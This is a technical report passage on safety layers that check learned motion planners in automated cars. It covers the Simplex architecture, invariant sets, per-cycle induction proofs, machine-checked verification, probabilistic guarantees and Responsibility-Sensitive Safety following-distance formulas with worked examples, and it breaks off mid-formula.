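# Verified safety layers around learned motion planners in automated driving

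## What a safety layer does and the terms needed to discuss it

A motion planner is the part of an automated car's software that decides where the car should be over the next few seconds. Perception software first turns camera, radar and lidar data into a picture of the road and the people using it. The planner uses this picture to make a plan, which a controller then turns into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers used to write planners by hand, as rules or as optimisation problems, and many still do. But hand-written rules don't cover every situation in messy traffic, and over the last decade a growing number of teams have trained neural networks to do the planning. These networks can drive very well on average, but they are usually too complex for anyone to prove that they will never do something dangerous. A safety layer is a separate component that checks each of the network's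 plans before the car acts on it, and changes or replaces any plan that it cannot show to be safe.

### What the planner puts out

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into route planning (which streets to take), behaviour planning (follow, change lane, yield) and trajectory planning. A trajectory is a list of positions with times attached, or the equivalent list of acceleration and steering commands. Several times a second, the planner produces a new trajectory from the latest picture of the road, so the car usually executes only the first fraction of a second of each. A trajectory that ends badly may therefore do no harm, because a newer one will replace it. But a first half-second that seems harmless can take the car to a place from which every continuation is bad, and a safety layer has to catch that case.

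A learned planner is a neural network, trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, that outputs a driving action or a trajectory. Some learned planners output steering and throttle directly, and others output several candidate trajectories.

In imitation learning, engineers collect recordings of human driving and adjust the network until its output resembles what the human did in the same situation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network that drifts slightly from what the human would do reaches situations that are rare in the recordings, does worse there, and drifts further. Training on artificially disturbed recordings helps because it gives the network some examples of recovery. In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for progress and a penalty for crashes, and training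 raises its expected total.

Either way, training improves average performance, and one terrible output in a situation that comes up once in a million miles barely changes the average. Test scores are mostly averages too. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports results for FlowDrive\*, a learned planner with some hand-written post-processing, on nuPlan, a benchmark that replays recorded traffic in simulation. FlowDrive\* scored 92.96 out of 100 over 1,118 scenarios, but in the same run it had 25 collisions that the benchmark counted as its fault. The true number is probably lower, because when Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 collisions that remained with their own system, they judged ten to be benchmark artefacts that no planner could have avoided. On ten scenarios from a harder benchmark, in which crashed cars block the way, FlowDrive\* scored zero.

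More testing narrows this gap but doesn't close it. A high mean score over a thousand scenarios limits how often bad outcomes happen in scenarios from the same source, but not how bad the worst one can be. For scenarios from other sources, it limits neither. Hu and colleagues add that driving data violate the usual statistical assumption of independent, identically distributed samples, so claims about how networks generalise have little theoretical support.

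Timing has the same problem. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out that the software and chips that run neural networks are designed for a short average response time, while their worst-case response time can vary widely. A good plan that arrives late can be as useless as a bad one, so a safety layer also needs an action to take when no proposal arrives.

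### One planning cycle

With a safety layer in place, each planning cycle runs like this:

1. The learned planner reads the current scene and proposes a trajectory.
2. The checker, the part of the safety layer that decides on acceptance, tests the proposal against a model of how the car and the other road users can move.
3. If the proposal passes, it goes through untouched. If it fails, the layer puts something else in its place or alters it (by replacement, projection or masking, which differ in ways that matter later).
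4. The car's controller follows the result until the next cycle.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write the middle two steps as a single function. It takes the vehicle's state *x* and the desired input *u*<sub>des</sub>, and returns the actual input *u*<sub>act</sub>. The function is designed first to keep the vehicle within its safety constraints and, subject to that, to keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close as possible to *u*<sub>des</sub>. The main attraction of this approach is that the function doesn't depend on the planner's inner workings, so engineers can retrain the network every week without redoing the safety argument.

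Le Large and colleagues' system, also called Mosaic, is an example of this cycle. At every time step, two planners, FlowDrive\* and the rule-based PDM-Closed, each propose a trajectory. The checker projects every other road user forward in a straight line at its current speed and rejects a trajectory if this forecast shows an at-fault collision within two seconds. A scoring function picks the better of the trajectories that pass. If neither passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². At least one planner failed the check in 0.70% of 166,806 time steps, and both failed in 197 steps (0.12%).

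In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the system commits to a recovery trajectory once it has passed the check, instead of starting afresh at each step, so that a manoeuvre with several stages can be completed. A lighter set of guards monitors for new hazards during the manoeuvre. When the manoeuvre ends, the system checks the ordinary planner's proposals again and hands control back if one passes.

An intervention is any cycle in which the car executes something other than what the learned planner proposed. Interventions can keep the car from making progress, and a layer that kept it parked would meet almost any collision requirement. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such checks protect against collisions and leaving the road but don't establish whether the vehicle can still complete its trip. A permissive layer rejects few safe proposals.

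### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the standard pattern for combining an untrusted controller with a trusted one. It is older than learned driving. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses factories and defence systems that kept running outdated software because any change might bring the plant down. It describes a production line whose manager refused a proven improvement in yield because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the process completely.

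Redundancy, the traditional protection, did not help. Suppose three computers run the same program and the majority output wins. If one is upgraded, the other two outvote it, so even a good upgrade has no effect. If two are upgraded, they outvote the third, even when the new version has a bug. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox, and they avoided it by checking the state of the physical plant instead of comparing outputs. The new controller can issue any command as long as the plant stays within agreed limits, and a trusted controller takes over when those limits are broken. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum balanced by software, inviting the audience to insert bugs while it ran, and they reported that control could get better but never worse. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the pattern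 to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

The architecture has three parts:

- an untrusted high-performance controller, which in automated driving is the learned planner;
- a trusted simple controller, which is the fallback;
- a monitor that switches between them, which is the checker with its switch.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. The example pairs a very fast, unverified sorting program with a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or alter items. The system checks the fast program's output in one pass and uses it if it is in order and arrived on time. Otherwise, the system runs bubble sort. The combination always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program does.

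Unlike a sorted list, a steering command cannot be tested for *correctness*. Sha proposes a weaker test: whether the vehicle, after executing the command, would still be in a state that the simple controller can handle. If so, the command is allowed, even though it has not been shown to be correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the well-understood control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

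The untrusted controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which did not need a model of why the pilot had stopped flying, then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

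Using a neural network as the untrusted component changes the engineering much more than the logic. Sha requires, among other conditions, that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one and that the simple one always runs on time. A fallback that shares memory and processor time with a large network may meet neither condition. Nesti and colleagues therefore put the network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one chip, with a real-time operating system on the safety side, and tested this arrangement on a pendulum and a small rover. They also warn that switching between two controllers can cause instability even if each behaves well on its own.

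### Safe set, invariant set, fallback

The safe set is the set of states in which the safety specification holds. A state includes everything the model tracks, so speed as well as position. For a car driving towards a wall, the safe set contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall.

That is clearly not enough. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It is in the safe set, and it is going to crash. What a checker needs is an invariant set: a set of states that some available control can keep the vehicle inside indefinitely. A useful one lies wholly within the safe set. In the wall example, let *d* be the distance to the wall and *v* the speed towards it, and choose units in which the strongest possible braking equals 1. Then

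- the safe set is *d* ≥ 0;
- the largest invariant set inside it consists of the states with *d* ≥ 0 in which the car is either not approaching the wall or satisfies *v*² ≤ 2*d*.

The second condition requires the stopping distance, *v*²/2, to be no greater than the distance left. In states that satisfy *d* ≥ 0 but fail this condition, the car has not crashed yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. A checker that intervenes only when the car reaches the edge of the safe set is therefore always too late. A checker that keeps the car inside the invariant set at every cycle can do so forever, which makes a proof by induction possible.

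The largest invariant set assumes the best possible driving from that moment on. A real layer has a fallback, a simpler controller or stored manoeuvre that takes over when the layer rejects a proposal. The layer can treat a state as recoverable only if its own fallback works from there. If the fallback only brakes, any state that requires swerving is unrecoverable. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of mobile-phone networks, describes confusing safe states with recoverable ones as a common error in applied work. The paper also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the controller it replaces, because otherwise the fallback could not undo what that controller did.

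There are two ways to check whether a state is recoverable. Engineers can compute the boundary of an invariant set in advance, which leaves little computation for run time but becomes very hard as the number of state variables grows. Alternatively, the layer can simulate the fallback from the current state during each cycle to see where it ends. Hobbs and colleagues note that the simulation can stop once it reaches a small set already known to be invariant, and for ground vehicles a standstill in a safe location works well, because a stopped car can stay stopped. The specification has to define whether the middle lane of a motorway counts as a safe location, since this can't be settled mathematically.

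Terms vary between authors, which can mislead readers who compare papers. Hobbs and colleagues and Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use "constraint set" for what this report calls the safe set. Both reserve "safe set" for a set that the vehicle can also remain inside. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* uses "safe set" as this report does. In work on Simplex, the states that the trusted controller can hold are often called the "safety region", as in *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration*.

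### Four things that go by the same name

"Safety layer" can mean at least four things, and they support very different claims.

A proved safety layer has a list of assumptions (how hard cars can brake, how quickly the system responds, what the sensors detect) and a theorem that if those assumptions hold, no proposal from the planner can lead the car to violate the specification. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about distances and braking, is the best-known basis for such a layer in driving. The theorem applies to a model of the system, and Hobbs and colleagues state bluntly that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system departs significantly from it.

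A rule-based sanity check tests proposals against sensible rules, without a formal proof of safety. Mosaic's two-second collision check is one, although Le Large and colleagues call it verification. Removing it raised at-fault collisions from 16 to 40. Each planner had 25 under its original built-in check, so the improvement over those checks is smaller. It also combines two changes, since the shared check works at all speeds and brakes about twice as hard. The check's forecast assumes that every other car holds its speed, so it does not account for a leading car that brakes sharply. The check also does not test whether the car could still stop safely after the two seconds. Le Large and colleagues kept it simple on purpose, and attribute four of the 16 remaining collisions to the limits of the forecast and to perception noise.

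A learned critic is a second model that scores the planner or its output. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists several kinds, including detectors for scenes unlike the training data and models trained on labelled examples to recognise signs of coming failure. The paper proposes a monitor that checks whether a planner's trajectory matches the planner's own written description of the intended manoeuvre. This could catch a class of faults, but a plan can match its description and still be dangerous. Like the planner, a learned critic performs well on average but has no bound on its worst-case performance. It may be worth having, but it cannot provide a guarantee unless someone verifies it separately.

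Emergency braking is an action and does not itself check the plan. It starts when a collision looks imminent or when the layer has no acceptable proposals left. In Mosaic, the emergency stop does not have to pass the check that the planners' proposals must pass. *AutoAgent0* states that its last-resort braking lacks the assurance of a checked trajectory, and that check is itself only a threshold on a driving score. A proved layer may also use nothing but braking as its fallback, but it has established, before accepting the previous plan, that braking would still be enough.

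### Two cars in one lane

The methods for checking a plan are easiest to compare on a single case. Two cars drive in the same lane. The follower is automated and has a learned planner with a safety layer. The leader can move in any way that is physically possible.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed of both cars | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| Follower's response time | 0.5 s |
| Follower's acceleration | at most 2 m/s² |
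| Follower's assured braking | 4 m/s² |
| Leader's braking | at most 8 m/s² |

The response time is the delay between when the leader starts braking and when the follower does. In the worst case the follower is still speeding up during that half-second, so its acceleration needs a limit. "Assured" braking is the deceleration that the follower is guaranteed to reach. It may brake harder, but the argument must not depend on that. The figures are close to those in use. nuPlan sets the limit of comfortable braking at 4.05 m/s², and Mosaic's emergency stop uses 8 m/s².

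So the leader may brake twice as hard as the follower is guaranteed to. The safe set contains every state in which there is still a gap between the cars. The invariant set is smaller, and how much smaller depends on all the numbers in the table.

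## Stating what the layer guarantees and proving it

A formal guarantee is still possible when the planner is a neural network, but it must be about the safety layer and the car, and assume nothing about what the network proposes. The guarantee holds only under certain conditions on the vehicle, the sensors, the computer and the other drivers. On a real road, most of the doubt is about whether those conditions hold, because the logic itself is short.

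### The safety function

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the guarantee in a compact form. Let *s* be the state of the traffic scene and *a* an action, such as an acceleration command or the first piece of a trajectory. The checker computes a safety function:

- φ(*s*, *a*) = 1 if the checker has verified that *a* is safe in *s*;
- φ(*s*, *a*) = 0 otherwise.

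The provably safe action set, *A*<sub>φ</sub>(*s*), contains every action for which φ(*s*, *a*) = 1. A value of 0 means only that the checker could not show the action to be safe. The set may therefore leave out safe actions, which makes the layer less permissive, but it must never include an unsafe one.

The checker returns 1 only if it establishes that every state that could follow the action satisfies the safety specification and has at least one verified action of its own. It has to cover every possible next state because the other drivers' actions aren't known in advance.

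This definition is circular if taken literally, because it defines verified actions in terms of later verified actions. Krasowski and colleagues avoid the circularity with the two recoverability checks described earlier. The checker either tests whether all the following states lie inside a precomputed invariant set, or predicts the reachable set (all the states the vehicles could occupy at a given time) under the proposed action and a fixed sequence of later ones. In the second case, the predicted states must all be safe, and the final ones must lie in a set already known to be safe. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and control barrier functions are other ways to compute φ, and the proof has much the same structure for all of them.

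No layer can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision, because a car standing in a queue cannot stop a lorry from hitting it from behind. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers therefore often weaken the specification to legal safety, under which the automated vehicle is not at fault for a crash that other road users make inevitable. Engineers then have to prove only that the layer keeps the vehicle from causing a crash itself.

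### The proof, one cycle at a time

Krasowski and colleagues prove that if the system starts in a state with a verified action, some sequence of verified actions keeps it safe from then on. But a layer in a moving car must also have the next action in that sequence ready. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), for example, each planned trajectory comes with a fail-safe trajectory, which the verifier checks against every area that other road users could occupy.

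If the layer stores a fallback, the statement to prove for each cycle is that *the car is in a safe state and the layer holds a fallback that it has verified from that state.* The proof is by induction and has four steps.

1. *Start.* The layer lets the planner drive only from a state in which it already holds a verified fallback. A parked car will do. The statement is true in the first cycle.
2. *Accept.* The planner proposes *a*. The checker works out every state that could follow and looks for a fallback that works from all of them. If it finds one, and nothing unsafe can happen on the way, the car executes *a* and the new fallback replaces the old one. The statement is true in the next cycle.
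3. *Keep.* If the checker finds no such fallback, or runs out of time, or receives no proposal, the car executes the next piece of the old fallback. The layer verified that whole manoeuvre earlier, so the rest of it still works from wherever the car now is. Again the statement is true in the next cycle.
4. *Repeat.* Whichever branch the layer took, the next cycle begins as this one did. The fallback ends in a state that the car can hold indefinitely, so the layer never runs out of manoeuvre.

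In the example of two cars in one lane, both are moving at 20 m/s with a gap of 36 m, and each cycle lasts as long as the half-second response time. The planner proposes to hold speed. In the worst case, the leader brakes at 8 m/s² throughout the cycle, so it covers 9 m and slows to 16 m/s while the follower covers 10 m. This reduces the gap to 35 m. The follower then needs 50 m to stop at its assured 4 m/s², and the leader needs 16 m, so braking avoids a collision if the gap is more than 34 m. The 35 m gap is enough, so the checker accepts the proposal.

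Suppose the leader did brake, and the planner proposes to hold speed again. After another half-second, the gap would be 32 m, and braking would need 41 m. The checker rejects the proposal, the follower brakes, and the cars come to rest one metre apart.

The argument holds for every *a*, so it doesn't depend on the size, architecture, training data or reward function of the network that produces *a*. The car would be just as safe with a random number generator in place of the network, although it would spend much of the trip braking. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned component supplies the skilled driving and the layer determines whether its output may reach the vehicle.

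### Verifying the network instead

The alternative is to prove that the network itself never produces an unsafe action. The car would then need no checker or fallback, which is an advantage where no good fallback exists.

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, explain why verifying the network directly is out of reach for the planners people want to use. A verification tool takes a box of possible inputs and computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs. To assess safety, it must then carry those bounds through the vehicle's motion and back into the network at each time step. The bounds are always a little too wide, and the excess grows with the size of the network. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set of positions grew without limit while the actual trajectories stayed close together.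 Nath and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred neurons, but generative planners, which produce whole trajectories the way image generators produce pictures, often have millions.

That ceiling applies to controllers in a feedback loop. Zheng and colleagues cite tools that have verified properties of larger perception networks, but over a given set of inputs rather than a long drive. The field is active, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues still advise against trying to prove a whole foundation model correct, and would spend the effort on the interfaces and monitors around it.

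Nath and colleagues instead certify a smaller network, a tracking controller of at most 100 neurons that only has to steer the robot along a given path. They train it to follow one fixed trajectory from the planner. The tool then analyses the controller together with the robot's equations of motion, for a box of starting states and any disturbance up to a fixed limit. If the reachable set touches no obstacle and ends in the goal area, they add the trajectory to a library. At run time, the planner proposes a trajectory and the robot follows the library entry closest to it.

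In one simulated quadcopter task, 78.5% of 126 trajectories from a diffusion planner were safe when the vehicle executed them directly, and 94.4% were safe when the small controller tracked them. When a trajectory was certified, every starting state in the chosen set was provably safe. The certificates covered 100 time steps, which is five seconds for the quadcopters and ten for a wheeled robot. Computing a certificate took 52 to 101 seconds for the wheeled robot and about 36 minutes for a quadcopter with 12 state variables. Checking stored sets against a new obstacle layout took about 0.12 seconds.

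The method therefore suits manoeuvres that engineers can prepare in advance. Nath and colleagues tested ground robots and quadcopters among fixed obstacles. A motorway is harder because the obstacles include moving vehicles with human drivers. As with an ordinary safety layer, the large planner remains unverified, and the proof instead covers a component small enough to verify.

### A machine-checked proof for one lane

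The induction above is easy to write on paper and easy to get wrong in detail, for instance when a car stops halfway through a cycle. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, had a computer check every step of such a proof. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. Their subject was a challenge problem about a neural network driving on a simulated highway, and the model makes these assumptions:

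- The road is a single straight lane with one other car on it, either ahead or behind.
- Neither car reverses or exceeds a speed limit *V*.
- The other car can change its acceleration at any moment, within fixed limits.
- The automated car's controller runs at least once every *T* seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals.
- The automated car can always brake at a certain assured rate and accelerate at another, although the force it actually gets may vary.
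- At the start, the fallback would still avoid a crash.

Under these assumptions the cars never collide, however long the trip. Prebet and colleagues proved this by finding a condition that every cycle preserves, so the prover doesn't have to simulate the trip. KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to complete the main proof for the case where the automated car is behind.

The condition for accepting a proposal is worth seeing. Let *v* be the follower's speed, *b* its assured braking, *u* the leader's speed and *B* the leader's hardest braking. If the follower will still be moving after *T* seconds, and proposes an acceleration *a* that is weaker than its assured braking, the condition rearranges to

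gap > *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*).

The first two terms are the distance that the follower covers before it can react. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the leader's stopping distance. If the follower brakes at the assured rate or harder, *T* drops out, because it is already doing what the fallback would do. For the two cars at 20 m/s, with *T* = 0.5 s, this gives:

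| Proposal | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² or harder | more than 25 m |
| Hold speed | more than 35 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | more than 40.4 m |

In the model, the planner is a command that picks any acceleration within the car's limits, so the theorem covers every possible planner. A separate proof connects this command to the simulator's network, whose three outputs are braking, idling and accelerating. A tool called ModelPlex then turns the proved model into the checker, a formula that a program can evaluate in each cycle.

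The theorem has limits that matter on a road. The model omits measurement error and the delay while the brakes build up force. When the automated car is in front, its fallback is to accelerate away, and the proof assumes that the car behind obeys the same speed limit. The theorem doesn't cover driving with one car ahead and another behind, where the two fallbacks could require opposite actions.

Prebet and colleagues also used the formula to test two networks directly, by searching for any input at which the network would violate it. They had trained the first network in the simulator's ordinary traffic, where the car in front rarely brakes hard, and the search found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs. In 1,000 simulated runs in which the leader braked hard and the follower had only its assured braking, the car controlled by this network crashed 996 times. With the checker and fallback in place,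 the same network had no crashes, and its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47.

The second network was smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, and its training included emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the search still found 11,059 regions of unsafe inputs. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes when the lead vehicle braked, so the network still needed the safety layer.

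### What the theorem depends on

In *Safe AI for CPS*, a paper on software-controlled physical systems, Fulton and Platzer extend a safety proof to any learned policy, with the usual caveat that the model must match the real system. Each condition supports a particular step of the four-step proof.

| Condition | Example of a failure | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle moves as modelled | A wet road reduces braking from 4 to 3 m/s² | *Keep*: the stored manoeuvre no longer stops the car in time |
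| The sensors are accurate within a known bound | The measured gap is 2 m too long | *Accept*: the true state is not one that the checker considered |
| Other road users stay within their bounds | The leader hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once | *Accept*: the next state lies outside the computed set |
| The layer meets its deadline | The switch to the fallback happens one cycle late | *Keep*: the car is no longer where the manoeuvre begins |
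| The fallback works | The fault that stopped the planner also disables the brakes | *Keep*: the car has nothing to execute |
| The code matches the proof | A sign error makes φ return 1 for an unsafe action | *Accept*: the layer passes an action that it never verified |

A late result from the checker does no harm by itself, because the layer can treat it as a rejection, but the fallback must be on time.

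Small violations of the proof's assumptions can be enough to cause a collision. In the second cycle of the worked example, the gap is 35 m, the leader is braking from 16 m/s and the follower is still travelling at 20 m/s. If the wet road allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the follower needs almost 67 m to stop but has only 51 m, so it hits the stationary leader at nearly 10 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the road allows. A two-metre error in the first measurement would also cause a collision, though at a much lower speed.

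Several conditions for the proof failed even in the simulator that Prebet and colleagues used. In the default configuration, the "brake" action lowered the target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15. They had to train new networks with a different set of actions before the proof applied. The simulator also advances time in coarse steps, and in 40 of the 8,713 crashes the car would have crashed even with an emergency brake, which the theorem rules out. Finer time steps removed these spurious crashes. They also wrote their monitor in Python, without the verified compilation that would extend the proof to the running code.

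The usual defence is to make the model pessimistic. Krasowski and colleagues require it to be conformant, meaning that it covers all safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. It may be much simpler than reality as long as it errs on the cautious side. Fulton and Platzer's example adds a bounded disturbance to the car's acceleration and computes stopping distances from the weakest braking that could result. For the two cars, allowing for a 1 m/s² loss of braking raises the gap needed for the braking fallback from 25 m to almost 42 m. A more pessimistic model keeps the theorem true in more weather conditions, but it restricts the planner even in good weather.

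A layer can also check whether the conditions of its proof still hold. ModelPlex can produce a model monitor, which compares the motion the sensors observe with the motion the equations allow. It is less clear what should happen when the two differ. Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm lifts the restrictions on the learner, because the proof no longer supports them, and lets it take any action. That would be a poor default for a car in traffic. A cautious stop would also be unproven at that point, but it will usually do less damage. Prebet and colleagues had a related problem: their simulator departed from the model so often that a full model monitor would have switched their shield off in most situations. They relaxed the monitor to check only the most safety-critical parts.

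Two of the conditions are open research problems. The first is that the proof needs an accurate state. Fulton and Platzer point out that nobody has a general formal specification of correct perception, and Zheng and colleagues, writing in 2026, still report that errors enter unnoticed when sensor data is turned into a symbolic picture of the scene, and that these errors invalidate the reasoning that follows. The second is that, for layers that learn their constraints from driving data, it remains difficult to prove recursive feasibility in situations unlike the data, as the review by Hu and colleagues notes. Recursive feasibility means that a safe option now always leaves a safe option later, which *accept* and *keep* establish together.

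### Hard, probabilistic and empirical claims

The claim proved above is a hard guarantee that no sequence of events within the stated bounds, however unlikely, leads to a violation. Fulton and Platzer argue that a safety proof must cover even a disturbance with only a 5% chance of occurring, because it will occur over a long enough drive.

A probabilistic guarantee allows some failures and limits how many. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, builds on a test by Lin and Bansal that shows how such a claim works. Engineers draw *N* starting states at random, simulate the car from each one for a fixed time, and count the runs that become unsafe, *k*. They choose a tolerated failure rate ε and a risk β of being wrong. If

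Σ<sub>*i*=0…*k*</sub> C(*N*, *i*) ε<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − ε)<sup>*N*−*i*</sup> ≤ β,

then, with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of starts leads to a failure. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer if the true rate were ε. For a run of tests with no failures it reduces to (1 − ε)<sup>*N*</sup>, so showing a failure rate below one in a thousand with 99.9% confidence takes 6,905 clean simulations. A rate below one in a million takes about 6.9 million.

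The great advantage of this method is that it works for a checker of any complexity, including a neural network. But the result holds only for starts drawn from the same distribution, over the same length of time, with the simulated road users behaving as they did in the test. For example, Prebet and colleagues' second network completed 1,000 runs without a crash, which would support a claim that its crash rate is below about 0.7%, with 99.9% confidence, for starts like those in the test. Yet the verifier picked out starts that led to thousands of crashes.

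Probabilistic claims allow a more permissive layer. In Hu's simulated example, a car meets a person who may be a pedestrian, moving at up to 2 m/s along one axis, or a Segway rider, moving at up to 8 m/s. A worst-case layer must always allow for both. Hu's filter drops one possibility when the car's estimate of its probability falls below 0.2, and then plans for a smaller range of movement. The estimate can be wrong, and in the simulation an adversarial person learned to move in ways that kept the car undecided. Hu therefore certifies the filter where the estimate is likely to be reliable, which yields a larger verified set than testing everywhere at once.

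A "provably" safe policy can still be allowed to fail with some probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), for example, aims for a policy that is "provably ε-safe", where ε is the permitted probability of failure.

An empirical claim reports test results without a theorem. Nath and colleagues give two examples of how it can mislead. In the first, a million random simulations produced only seven collisions, while the reachable set overlapped the obstacle and so showed immediately that a collision was possible. (If the runs were independent draws, they would still support a probabilistic claim that the collision rate is below about 2 in 100,000.) In the second, a neural control barrier function overrode the controller whenever an input looked unsafe, as a proved filter would, but only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe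 because training had enforced the barrier condition only at sampled states.

Hard guarantees about road cars also depend on empirical claims. The proof for the two cars assumes that the leader cannot brake harder than 8 m/s², a limit that only measurements of real cars can support. If the engineers raise the assumed limit to 10 m/s² to be safer, the gap the follower needs to hold its speed grows from 35 m to 40 m.

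## Checking plans with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and Safety Force Field

The proof in the last section requires a checker that determines in every cycle whether the fallback would still work after the planner's next move. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and Safety Force Field reduce this check to formulas about distances and speeds, which the safety layer evaluates for each nearby vehicle. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, published RSS in 2017, and the chip maker NVIDIA published an introduction to Safety Force Field in 2019.

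Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because they thought test mileage could never establish safety. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and wanted automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing that by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. RSS instead expresses mathematically one interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. Its rules cover keeping a distance, changing lane, giving way, driving past hidden areas, and avoiding accidents caused by others where possible.

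### The safe following distance

RSS puts the duty to keep a distance on the car behind. The distance is safe if the follower would avoid a collision even when the leader brakes as hard as the rules allow, while the follower speeds up for its whole response time and then brakes only at its assured rate. The formula has the same terms as Prebet and colleagues' acceptance condition, with the response time *ρ* in place of *T* and with *a* now standing for the follower's greatest acceleration. As before, *v* and *u* are the speeds of the follower and the leader, *b* is the follower's assured braking and *B* the leader's hardest. The minimum safe distance is

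*d*<sub>min</sub> = max(0, *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)).

For the two cars at 20 m/s, the terms are:

- *vρ* = 10 m, which the follower covers in half a second at its present speed;
- *aρ*²/2 = 0.25 m, which it adds by accelerating;
- (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) = 55.125 m, its stopping distance from the 21 m/s it has reached by then;
- *u*²/(2*B*) = 25 m, the leader's stopping distance, which counts in the follower's favour.

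The total is 40.375 m, or about two seconds of driving. Prebet and colleagues apply their condition to the planner's proposal, so at a gap of 36 m their checker lets the follower hold its speed. RSS is less permissive because it tests the situation regardless of what the planner proposes, so at 36 m the follower has to brake.

The distance depends heavily on the assumptions. Changing one value at a time gives:

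| Assumption | Minimum safe distance |
|---|---|
| Values as above | 40.4 m |
| Response time 0.1 s | 28.0 m |
| Response time 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Follower's assured braking 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Follower's assured braking 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Leader's hardest braking 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| Leader's hardest braking 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 3 m to the required following distance. The follower's guaranteed braking rate has an even larger effect, and a wet road can change that rate within a minute.

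The formula can also fail when the follower has the better brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive it for a follower whose assured braking is weaker than the leader's hardest braking. If a car with assured braking of 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at no more than 4 m/s², both at 20 m/s, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the car would stop well short of where the lorry stops. But the gap shrinks by almost 2 m before the car slows to the lorry's speed, so a car one metre behind would hit the lorry. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sidorenko and colleagues that derives separate formulas for the two cases. A builder who uses the standard formula should check which case applies.

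For vehicles heading towards each other, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, including the distance each travels during its response time. Two cars at 20 m/s would need about 131 m if both had the follower's parameters.

### Sideways movement and the proper response

Sideways distance works in a similar way. RSS first maps a curved road onto a straight one, so that "lateral" means across the lane. It then assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and afterwards brake sideways until they stop drifting. If a car moves towards its neighbour at speed *w*, and *w*′ = *w* + *a*<sub>lat</sub>*ρ* is its speed after the response time, its reach is

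*r* = (*w* + *w*′)*ρ*/2 + *w*′²/(2*b*<sub>lat</sub>),

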